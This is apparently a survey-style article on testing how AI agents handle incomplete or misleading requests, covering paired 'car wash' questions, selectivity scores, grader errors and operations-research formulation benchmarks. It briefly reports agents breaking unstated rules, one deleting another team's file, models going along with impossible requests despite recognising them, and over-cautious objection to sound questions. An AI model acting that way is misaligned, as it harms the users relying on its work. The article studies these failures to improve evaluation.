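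Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four *harnesses*, the programs that supply a model with information and carry out its actions, totaling 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded only if it finished the work without breaking any of the complete version's rules. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result for the same model and harness on the complete version.

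| Version | Success | Runs that asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents succeeded half as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous, a gap of 12.5 points. But they asked many more questions when it was missing, and their estimated success rate with a user answering was 5 points higher than with an ambiguous goal. An ambiguous goal may therefore be the greater danger when somebody is available to answer, because the agent can find something plausible to do without asking. The estimates are optimistic, however, because they assume that the user supplies everything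 missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start, which the models in *Ambig-SWE* did not do.

Clarification did little to reduce constraint violations, mainly because agents rarely asked questions. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. When a constraint was missing, agents finished the work in 77.5 per cent of runs, slightly more than with the complete request, and broke a rule in every one of those runs. They asked a question in only 4.9 per cent of runs, although answers would have rescued about 65 per cent of those.

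The test's design also partly explains the zero success rate. In a meeting-scheduling task, the version with the missing constraint drops the ban on opening protected material and adds the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction will break the omitted rule. A fairer test would leave out a constraint that the goal implies.

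The harness can matter as much as the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6 per cent of runs with altered requests, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses. When NullClaw's results are excluded, the asking rate varied more between models than between harnesses. Moving from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on the altered tasks by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Testers should therefore test the combination of model and harness that people will use.

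### DiscRun-Bench: hazards in the data

Sometimes the request is sound but the data are misleading. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, describe a file in which each row lists all the companies in a share index on one date, separated by commas. A system that reads only the first company in each row will produce a normal-looking table of returns, but for one company instead of the whole index.

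DiscRun-Bench has ten families of tasks, each built on data with known hazards. One version of each request names no hazard, and others point to a particular one, so the tester can see whether a system failed to find a hazard or found it but could not handle it. The test scores the correctness of the data separately from whether the system warned the user, because a system can produce the right numbers without mentioning that they cover only part of the period, or give every appropriate warning and still get the numbers wrong.

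Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 57 per cent of the hazards that the request did not name. When it had to report particular hazards, usually after a hint, it reported 76 per cent. Adding a planning step before the work and a checking step afterwards raised these rates to 74 and 93 per cent, and the overall rate from 74 to 90 per cent. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that the model had often been able to notice hazards but had not been prompted to mention them. They detect warnings by searching for keywords, which could favour a system that writes more about possible problems. The improvement persisted when they excluded tasks that shared vocabulary with the added instructions, but they measured it on only one model.

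The averages also hide large differences between hazards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 almost always noticed when data was in the wrong units, but missed 36 of 37 cases where the documentation did not match the file's format.

### False premises

A test of false premises needs sound questions as a control, because a system can catch every false premise by objecting to everything. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a model with an ordinary prompt explicitly objected to none of the false premises. When told to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74 per cent of them, but also to 57 per cent of the sound questions. In one case, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. A low refusal rate on sound questions does not by itself show that a system catches false premises. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a language model that runs on users' own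 devices refused only 0.7 per cent of answerable questions, but invented answers to 69.1 per cent of the questions with false premises.

*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) found that models typically detect contradictions more easily than plausible falsehoods. The planner's price of 11 contradicts the price list in the folder, but if the tester removed the list, the system would have nothing to compare the price with. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found that routine task requests suppress corrections of false claims, so a tester should put the wrong price in a request for a plan, not in a quiz question.

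The tester should also record separately any case where a system uses the right fact without pointing out the error. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, counts both missed false premises and needless corrections, but it gives credit for silent corrections. By that rule, a system that planned with the price of 20 and said nothing would pass, although the planner would still believe that the firm charges 11. Most of these studies used small models, so they are more useful for designing tests than for judging today's best systems.

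### How closely the tests resemble real requests

Simulated users probably answer too readily. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user, which had the complete problem and could even name the files that needed changing, may be more cooperative than real people. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) based three simulated personalities on real conversations between developers and coding agents: experts who settled matters quickly, vague users who talked at length but revealed little, and users who changed their requirements along the way. The models' results varied substantially with the personality. Models that asked more effective questions did not necessarily write better statements of the requirements afterwards, so a tester should also check how the system used the answers.

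Real clients can also be confidently wrong. Kimball's engineer would probably have said yes if a statistician had asked whether his nineteen numbers were a sample of particle sizes. Some simulated users should therefore hold mistaken beliefs, as Liu and colleagues' simulated users do.

Artificial gaps may also be easier to spot than real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their machine-written summaries with incomplete reports from real users, and found more code, error messages, links and unfinished sentences in the real reports. A model might recognise the artificial versions by their lack of detail without knowing what is missing. Including some short but complete requests in the test would expose this.

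Real conversations are a better source of gaps, but they rarely come with a verified complete version of the request. Liu and colleagues examined 100 conversations between users and coding agents and found that 56 per cent of the opening instructions omitted something the work turned out to need. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project. To turn such a conversation into a test, someone has to judge whether the user left out a requirement or changed their mind.

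Finally, some users want a sensible guess and no questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The model asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, and its partial progress on the tasks improved by 25.6 and 16.7 points respectively. The tester has to specify how valuable the user's time is before scoring the questions, because whether the extra progress justified the extra questions depends on it.

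*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) allows for such users by sorting responses according to whether the system asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no awareness of a gap. If the factory's planner is busy, a plan that opens with "I have assumed that none of the 1,200 units come from stock" may be better than a question. But if the system also places the orders, the planner may read the assumption too late to correct it.

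## Testing unstated requirements with paired questions

Some requirements are too obvious for anyone to write down, so a tester can't delete them from a request. In February 2026 a question with such a requirement spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. In the original post, ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. Walking is a sensible way to cover 50 metres, but it doesn't meet the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash.

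Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models the question, and 42 answered "walk", mostly arguing that a short walk is efficient and saves fuel. He calls this "correct reasoning about the wrong problem". When he asked each model ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people given just two buttons and no further context, only 71.5 per cent chose driving, the correct answer.

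### Why "drive" proves little

A model can give the right answer without considering where the car is. In Wunderlich's first round, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it kept the argument but concluded "walk" every time. A more ordinary possibility is that a model has learned to treat driving as the safe answer to any walk-or-drive question, in which case it would pass every run. Adding more questions doesn't help if the safe answer is right in all of them. *BrainBench* (2026), on which the best of eight models scored 80.3 per cent, has this limitation because each of its 100 brainteasers stands alone.

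In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose asking each question in two versions, one where the hidden constraint applies and one where a small edit removes it. For example, the edited version might have the person go to the car wash to buy a gift card. Walking is then the better answer, so a model that always recommends driving gets that version wrong.

Let *p*A be how often a model chooses the action that the constraint calls for (here, driving) when the constraint applies, and *p*R how often it chooses the same action when the constraint is absent. The model's *selectivity* is

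S = *p*A − *p*R.

A model that always drives has *p*A = 1 and *p*R = 1, so S = 0. One that always walks, or tosses a coin, also gets 0. Only a model that drives when the car is needed and walks when it isn't can score 1. These are some of the results on CORE-100, a set of 100 such pairs:

| | *p*A | *p*R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always drives | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
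| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so an ordinary test, which checks only for missed constraints, would have given it a perfect score. But in 18 per cent of trials it acted on a constraint that wasn't there.

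The average of a model's accuracy on the two versions is (1 + S)/2, so ordinary accuracy overstates it by

*p*A − (1 + S)/2 = ½ [*p*R − (1 − *p*A)].

Ordinary accuracy overstates a model's performance by half the difference between its rate of over-applying constraints and its rate of missing them. For Claude Opus 4.6, that difference is 0.184, so the overstatement is about 9 percentage points. All ten models that Li and colleagues tested over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so ordinary accuracy overstated the performance of every one.

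### How Li and colleagues built the pairs

Li and colleagues began with a broader collection, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). Each of its 500 prompts combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with a hidden constraint. HOB also includes versions without the constraint, but these often change other details. For example, the car-wash question mentions a road trip, which the version without the constraint replaces with a friend's birthday. The two versions of a scenario also differ in length by 10.2 words on average, so a model might change its answer because of the wording rather than the constraint.

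The twin scenarios in CORE-100 differ by one fact. For example, one scenario involves a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and its twin replaces "couch" with "lamp". Twins differ in length by a quarter of a word on average. Five people from a pool of 22 trained annotators judged each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario passed only if at least four of the five preferred the same action and two auditors agreed that nothing but the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 were included, and the researchers finalized the texts before showing them to any model. The car-wash question seems to have failed, since its HOB number is on a list of 15 scenarios that did not pass even after a rewrite.

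The human score of 0.867 is probably too high for people in general, because it comes from the same ratings used to select the scenarios, and scenarios on which people disagreed were excluded. The texts are also slightly stilted. The researchers planned to require an average naturalness of 4 out of 5 but lowered this to 3, because a minimum of 4 would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria.

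Each of the ten models answered every version seven times by choosing A or B, and a simple program read the choice. Two further versions of each scenario helped explain the misses. In the couch scenario, one stated the constraint outright ("the couch is far too heavy to carry") and the other added an irrelevant remark about the couch's cover. Stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant remark did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. The irrelevant remark had almost no effect on any model, so the improvement came from the content of the added clause, not the extra words.

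### The reordered ranking

Paired scoring changes which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first by *p*A but fourth by selectivity. DeepSeek R1 rises three places to second, while GPT-5.4 drops two places to ninth. Neighbouring places are uncertain, though, as the 95 per cent intervals for DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.82 to 0.92) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.74 to 0.89) overlap.

Selectivity also treats the two errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets the gift card, but someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. Suppose the two kinds of request are equally common and missing a constraint costs *k* times as much as over-applying one. The expected cost is then proportional to

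*k*(1 − *p*A) + *p*R.

With *k* = 1, DeepSeek V4 Pro does better than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.124 against 0.184). The two are equal when *k* is a little under 10, and above that Claude Opus 4.6 is better despite its lower selectivity. A tester should therefore report both rates and let the people who bear the consequences weigh them.

The same design works for agents. The agent that deleted another team's file could do the job twice, once when the other team is using the file and once when nobody needs it. An agent that never deletes anything would pass the first version but fail the second, because it wouldn't free up any space.

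### Where models still miss the constraint

Li and colleagues sorted the hidden constraints into five families. These are the rates for all ten models together:

| Constraint | Example | *p*A | *p*R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability: the means cannot do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| Validity: a precondition fails | Driving on a flat tyre | 99.5% | 21.5% |
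| Scope: the business does not offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Procedure: a step or time window rules it out | The shop is closed | 99.7% | 28.0% |

Models over-applied constraints at similar rates in every family, but most of the misses involved presence. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted, models recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time on average. On presence scenarios, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47 per cent of trials and Llama 4 Scout in 28 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. These percentages are rough because there were only 16 presence scenarios, but presence was also the hardest family in HOB for 12 of 14 models.

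To see how the constraint affects a decision, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can read. They compared the car-wash question with one about going out for coffee. At each distance they calculated

*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. If a model treated the constraint as decisive, *s* would stay below zero at every distance to the car wash. In six of the seven models it started above zero and fell below only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve but sat lower, as if the constraint were one more consideration to add to the distance.

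GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, but it answered correctly because it had hardly favoured walking to begin with, not because the constraint affected it more than Qwen3-32B. At 10 metres, its *s* was 0.9 for coffee and −2.1 for the car wash, so the constraint lowered *s* by 3.0 and the model answered "drive". Qwen3-32B's *s* fell by 3.5, from 8.4 to 4.9, which still left it over a hundred times as likely to answer "walk" as "drive".

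A model can reasonably be surer about driving 100 kilometres than 10 metres, so a sloping curve isn't a mistake in itself. Adding up considerations can also give the right answer, provided the constraint is given enough weight. When the researchers varied a price, or the distance to carry a heavy purchase, most models chose correctly at every value. Strong cues caused more errors, and on 19 HOB scenarios with three cue strengths, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 84.3 per cent as the cue weakened.

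### Knowing the constraint and not using it

Models that miss an unstated requirement often know the relevant fact. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, and added numbers that made them look like calculation problems. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the impossibility and declined in 54.8 per cent of cases. GLM-5.1 did so in 27.1 per cent, and in another 44.0 per cent it recognised the problem but went along with the request anyway. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task, the models answered more than 90 per cent correctly. The researchers had chosen requests that a strong model failed, so the scores don't indicate how often this happens in everyday use.

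Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations whether the constraint applied. Its accuracy was 94.5 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 88.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, both open-weight models. However, the two versions of a question also differ in wording, and the classifier may have picked up on that. In a more informative second experiment, they copied activations from a prompt that stated the constraint into a run on a prompt that left it unstated. Qwen3-14B moved strongly towards the right answer and changed little on the constraint-absent twins, while GPT-OSS-20B hardly moved. The cause of a missed constraint may therefore differ between models, though two models are too few to say how often.

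### Prompts that make the model name the task

If a model has the knowledge but doesn't apply it, a prompt might get the model to use it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question under six conditions, 20 times each. With no instructions, the model never answered correctly. In another condition, the prompt had the model work through four headings that job applicants use to structure their answers: Situation, Task, Action and Result.

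| Added to the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role, plus facts about the user, including where the car was parked | 6 of 20 |
| The role, plus the four headings | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the headings and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The Task heading seems to have made the difference. In all 17 successes with the headings alone, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, whereas in the three failures it had made the person the subject of the description. Telling the model that the car was in the driveway helped much less, because it could still answer "walk" based on the distance alone (100 metres in this version).

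Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same four headings in the prompt of a working product, an interview coach whose instructions had grown to more than 60 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with the short prompt, but in only 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 trials with two versions of the long one. The long prompt included the instruction to "lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before reasoning. In one manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the headings, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

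This supports Jo's explanation that the order matters, but the two prompts differ in many other ways, including length. Jo also didn't ask Claude Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, so it is unclear how much the headings contributed to its perfect score.

Neither experiment included a twin, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would also have scored 100 per cent. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing three prompts on four models with the CORE-100 pairs. One prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, another for a list of necessary conditions, and the third for the steps or resources that the goal requires. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a gain in selectivity that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The third prompt raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.88.

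A fourth prompt, analysed separately, asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. This raised the share of trials in which DeepSeek R1 over-applied constraints by 31 percentage points and lowered its selectivity to about 0.53. The model's accuracy when the constraint applied barely changed, so a test without twins would not have detected the harm.

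Jo's large gain is compatible with these small ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started out getting Jo's question wrong every time, so it had more room to improve than the four models in the paired study, which already chose correctly in 87 to 100 per cent of trials where the constraint applied. Those models could improve mostly by not over-applying constraints, and a prompt that draws attention to requirements is poorly suited to that. Jo's question also involves presence, the family of constraints that models miss most, while the paired results average over all five families.

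The order of reasoning and answering may matter here too. CORE-100 requires the answer on the first line, the order Jo found so damaging. A model that doesn't reason before it replies can't benefit much from an instruction to list conditions first. DeepSeek R1, which does reason first, had the only clear gain. But GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first, and it became slightly less selective with the same prompt, so order can't be the whole explanation. Testing Jo's four headings on pairs of presence questions, with the answer last, would help show whether order matters.

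A combined score for both versions can also mislead. On HOB, Llama 4 Scout answered 51.2 per cent of all questions correctly ten times out of ten, and the prompt asking for necessary conditions raised this to 57.8 per cent. But on questions where a hidden constraint applied, the share fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent, so the overall gain came from the questions without one. The feasibility prompts that Wu and colleagues tried raised scores substantially, but every request in that test is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks.

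### When the grader applies the wrong constraint

Testers often have a language model grade free-form answers and tell it what each question is meant to test. With paired questions, using the same notes for both twins can make the model mark correct answers wrong. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 responses whose correct marks they already knew. When it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. When they added notes describing the constraint from the original version, it still graded every response correctly where the constraint applied, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to constraint-absent twins as wrong.

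The grader had the right answer but enforced the constraint anyway. It was in effect marking answers to one question by the requirements of another, which is itself a wrong-problem error. Models had over-applied the constraint in 24 of the 120 constraint-absent responses (20 per cent), but this grader's marks would put the figure at 119, so every model would appear to ignore whether the constraint was there.

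Grading may also explain a contradiction between two studies by some of the same researchers. In the study that copied activations between prompts, Li and colleagues found that step-by-step thinking reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy on constraint-absent questions by 47 points. On CORE-100, where a program read the choices, the loss was 0.3 points. The earlier study used different scenarios and a single language model for all its grading. The CORE-100 figure is more trustworthy because the twins are better matched and no grader had to interpret the answers.

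A tester can avoid the problem by having the model choose between labelled options, or by writing separate grading notes for each version of the question. The tester can also check the grader against a few responses with known marks from both versions. A grader that agrees with people when the constraint is present can still misgrade nearly every response when it is absent.

### Newer models

Models newer than those in Wunderlich's test have given mixed answers to the car-wash question. In one poll by Opper, the company behind that test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all chose driving and said the car had to be there. Another Opper poll, *I want to wash my car*, covered a wider range of models and recorded 36 of 49 votes for walking. The question is now so well known that a model may have learned the answer from discussions of it. A twin question guards against this to some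 extent, because a memorised "drive" is wrong when the errand is to get a gift card.

The CORE-100 results date from July 2026, and nobody appears to have published paired scores for models released since then. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. Testing this would require matched pairs of requests in which the missing detail matters for one request but not the other.

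## Measuring problem formulation in operations research and statistics

In a walk-or-drive question, the final choice is the only evidence of how an AI system understood the task. Operations researchers write a problem as a mathematical model before a program solves it, so a tester can grade the model and the answer separately. Statisticians similarly choose a type of analysis and its variables before calculating anything.

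*OptArgus* (2026) describes the usual division of labour in operations research. A stakeholder describes the task in ordinary language, domain specialists interpret it, an operations research expert writes the model, and a technically trained modeller turns the model into code. An AI agent may now do everything after the first step.

### What an optimization model contains

An optimization model has four parts. The *decisions* are the quantities to choose, which in the factory example are how many units to get from each source. The *objective* is the quantity to maximize or minimize, here the total cost. The *constraints* rule out some choices, here because the factory needs 1,200 units and regular shifts can make only 1,000. The *data* are the fixed numbers, such as the prices. A program called a *solver* then finds the best decisions.

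*TACIT* (2026) has a small example in which the best plan assembles three machines without producing any motors. The numbers here are invented. A workshop has 6 hours. A motor takes 1 hour to build, a machine takes 2 hours to assemble, and each machine sells for 100. With *x* motors and *y* machines, the program solves

maximise 100*y*, subject to *x* + 2*y* ≤ 6, *x* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ 0.

The program runs without errors and correctly reports that the best plan is no motors and three machines (*x* = 0, *y* = 3), worth 300. But nobody will buy a machine without a motor, so the plan is worth nothing, and a better solver would only find it faster. Adding the missing constraint, *x* ≥ *y*, changes the best plan to two motors and two machines, worth 200.

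Correcting the plan doesn't necessarily correct the model. If the workshop's manager changes the plan to two motors and two machines, the system might infer that the workshop must build at least two motors. That rule gives the right plan for 6 hours, but for 12 hours it wrongly gives five machines and two motors.

Solvers do report some mistakes. *SemOPT* (2026) uses "syntactic error" for a program that fails to run or that the solver finds infeasible, meaning that no plan satisfies all the constraints. A "semantic error" is a program that runs but misrepresents the request. These categories don't quite match solution errors and wrong-problem errors. Suppose the workshop has promised two machines and the program wrongly requires two motors for each. The work would then need 8 hours, and the solver would report that no feasible plan exists. *SemOPT* would call this a syntactic error, although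 the fault is in the formulation.

The fact that a program runs without errors is weak evidence that it models the problem correctly. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a test in which 91.1 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs were feasible for the solver but only 0.5 per cent had the correct formulation.

Many benchmarks therefore compare the program's best value with a known one, but a wrong formulation can produce the right value. *OptArgus* found that up to 31.1 per cent of an AI model's matching values came from unfaithful formulations. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) found only 4 such cases among 359 programs. In one, the program had altered some links in a network, but the value was still right because the best route did not use them. The two studies tested different systems, so the rate probably depends heavily on the tasks and on how strictly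 the reviewers checked the formulations.

A tester can catch some of these cases by changing a number in the request and solving again. If each machine needed two motors, the correct plan for the workshop would change, but the faulty program would still recommend three machines. But an unchanged answer does not prove an error, because a constraint may be present without affecting the best plan. For example, storage space for 50 machines would make no difference to this workshop.

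### OR-License

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole job, from the client's first description to a finished plan. Its 31 tasks are built from paid consulting projects worth $3.68 million in total, which took an average of 4.7 months and about two experts each. The tasks come from ten industrial settings and include blending coal, scheduling food production and moving shared bikes between stations. The smallest needs a few dozen variables and the largest more than 11 million.

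An agent receives the client's brief and data files, and can ask a simulated client up to 200 questions. Experts listed the facts the client knows. For each question, one language model picks the relevant facts, a conventional program checks which of them the client may reveal (at most three new ones at a time), and a language model puts them into words. The client explains the business but gives no advice on modelling. In a separate check of 1,020 replies, 32 failed the experts' criteria. When a language model instead answered directly from the full problem statement, 28 per cent of its replies to ordinary questions revealed forbidden information or gave advice outside the client's role.

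A hidden program then checks whether the agent's plan satisfies the client's hard constraints. "Feasible" here describes the delivered plan, whereas a solver uses the word for the model. A delivery counts as feasible only if the plan passes in every test case. Another program recalculates the plan's cost or profit and compares it with the solution that the original experts delivered and the client accepted. For a cost,

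quality = expert's cost / agent's cost,

so 100 per cent matches the expert and a higher figure beats it. The overall score is the feasibility rate multiplied by the average quality of the feasible deliveries. Eleven models attempted each task five times, using the Claude Code harness.

| Model | Feasible deliveries | Quality when feasible | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 97.9% | 86.6% |
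| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 100.6% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.6% | 100.4% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.7% | 99.1% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4% | 100.0% | 77.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 74.2% | 98.2% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 99.4% | 69.3% |
| Hy4 preview | 66.5% | 100.6% | 66.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 65.2% | 99.5% | 64.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.6% | 101.0% | 63.2% |
| Hy3 | 45.2% | 96.9% | 43.8% |

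The models differed by 43 points in how often they delivered feasible plans, but by only 4 points in the quality of those plans. Grok 4.6 scored 13.45 points below the experts overall, and 11.61 of those points came from infeasible plans.

The quality figures overstate the models' performance somewhat, because each average covers only the tasks that the model managed, which may have been the easier ones. The experts automatically score 100 per cent because the benchmark contains only work that clients accepted. It therefore compares the agents with successful projects rather than with a typical consultant's work.

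Feasibility also depended on the harness. Switching to Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol's feasibility to 92.9 per cent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's to 79.4 per cent, but lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's to 36.8 per cent.

### Eight kinds of error

Experts read the agents' records and final work and sorted each confirmed error into one of eight categories by where it began. The examples below are invented and use the factory.

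| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem understanding | Planning next month's production instead of this month's |
| Data and parameter mapping | Reading a price per box as a price per unit |
| Decision representation | Choosing a monthly total when the factory needs a figure for each day |
| Static constraints | Leaving out the limit on regular shifts |
| Dynamic and state transitions | Forgetting that Monday's unsold stock is still there on Tuesday |
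| Uncertainty and information structure | Planning with sales figures that nobody will have until later |
| Objective and preferences | Minimising the cost per unit instead of the total cost |
| Implementation and delivery | Finding the right plan but saving it in an unreadable format |

Implementation was the largest error category for only two of the eleven models, GPT-5.6 Sol (33.3 per cent of its errors) and Hy3 (33.1 per cent). Static constraints made up 42.7 per cent of Claude Opus 5's errors. The objective and uncertainty categories together made up 69.0 per cent of Grok 4.6's errors and 70.5 per cent of Muse Spark 1.3's.

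Which category is largest depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the errors. Formulation has seven categories and implementation has one, so even GPT-5.6 Sol made two thirds of its errors outside implementation. But not every error in those seven categories is a misunderstanding. An agent may know that stock carries over from Monday to Tuesday and still write the wrong day in its code.

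### Whether infeasible means misformulated

Many of the failures probably occurred because these agents can solve problems but can't formulate them, though *OR-License* does not establish how many.

An agent can understand a constraint perfectly and still break it through a solution error. For example, if the solver can't finish a very large task within its one-hour limit, the agent may write its own search procedure, and a bug in that procedure may produce an infeasible plan.

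A feasible plan can also solve the wrong problem, as six tasks about shared bikes illustrate. In one of them, the agent must decide which bikes to move before it knows the demand, using four equally likely patterns from the past. If moving the bikes costs *M* and the losses under the four patterns are *L*₁ to *L*₄, the agent should minimise

*M* + (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃ + *L*₄) / 4.

The instructions for reviewers warn about a program that instead minimises

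(*M* + *L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃ + *L*₄) / 4,

which counts only a quarter of the cost of moving. Suppose a move costs 100 and would reduce the average loss by 60. The correct objective rejects the move, but the faulty one values its cost at 25 and accepts it. The resulting plan can satisfy every physical constraint, so for these six tasks experts also reviewed the code. Even then, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether the agent misunderstood the objective or misplaced a bracket.

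The shares of errors don't show what caused the failures either, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If a run contains three errors in static constraints and one missing file, static constraints account for 75 per cent of its errors, but the missing file alone would have been enough to make the delivery fail. They report how often reviewers agreed on the simulated client's replies, but not on the error categories.

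A more direct test would rerun the failed tasks with the experts' formulation supplied and calculate C − U, the rise in the success rate. Nobody has published this test for *OR-License*, but two other studies are informative. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), coding agents received exactly specified scheduling problems and found better schedules than the best published ones in three established problem families. One of the problems had 100,000 operations. The researchers acknowledge that their selection of problems may have favoured the agents, but the result suggests that a lack of solving skill isn't the main obstacle on well-specified tasks of this kind.

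*From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) comes closer to a paired test. It rewrote competition mathematics problems as realistic stories without making the reasoning harder, and 61 models scored an average of 13 points lower on the stories. Incorrect formulation accounted for most of the errors. In a second version, which turned stated conditions into subproblems, open-source models' scores fell by 34 points, but that version adds solving work as well as formulation work.

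"Formulation" also has a narrower meaning in this field. The scheduling study found that "a change of formulation" was decisive, meaning that the agents wrote the same problem in a different mathematical form. This changes how hard the problem is to solve but not what counts as a good schedule. Experts sometimes go further and guide their search with their own score instead of the client's objective. They did this on 38.7 per cent of the *OR-License* tasks, while the agents did it on 26.4 per cent. A reviewer should therefore judge the plan by the client's objective and not treat every substitute inside the program as an error.

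### When agents question the client

The agents could question the client at any time, but 87 to 98 per cent of their questions, depending on the model, came before they had written any code to solve the task. They rarely went back to the client when a result looked odd.

Later questions were often more likely to lead to a confirmed solution of a specific issue. Between 11 and 37 per cent of early questions did. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figure was about 56 per cent for questions asked when it had only an incomplete first draft of a plan. For Hy4 preview, it was 71 per cent for questions asked after the plan was complete but before it had passed the agent's own checks.

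The comparison favours late questions, though. A question counted as a success only if it concerned a definite issue whose solution the record confirmed. A routine early question such as "How much can regular shifts make?" might prevent an error but counted as a failure because nothing had gone wrong yet. The late questions were also few and came from agents that already knew what was puzzling them. The figures are a good reason to ask again when a draft looks wrong, but not to put off the early questions.

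Agents also often failed to follow up on important uncertainties. The experts looked for points where an agent could have investigated one. They counted an investigation as full if the agent formed a testable hypothesis, explained it, ran an experiment, interpreted the result and changed something because of it. The models did all of this in 24 to 45 per cent of cases.

### OR-Clarify and the decision to start

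*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) isolates the step before modelling. Its benchmark, OR-Clarify, contains 100 incomplete requests with 178 withheld requirements, called *hidden slots*. The agent questions a simulated user until it declares that it is ready to write the model, but it never has to write one.

Ge and colleagues define readiness by imagining every plausible way to fill the gaps in a request. If *B* is the set of these completions and φ(*c*) is the structure of the model that completion *c* leads to, the request is complete when

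{φ(*c*) : *c* in *B*} has exactly one member.

For example, a user may give a demand of 1,000 units without specifying whether the firm must meet it in full or can deliver some units late. The two readings lead to different constraints, so the agent should ask. The agent doesn't need to ask about a limit of 15,000 production hours, because its meaning as a constraint is clear.

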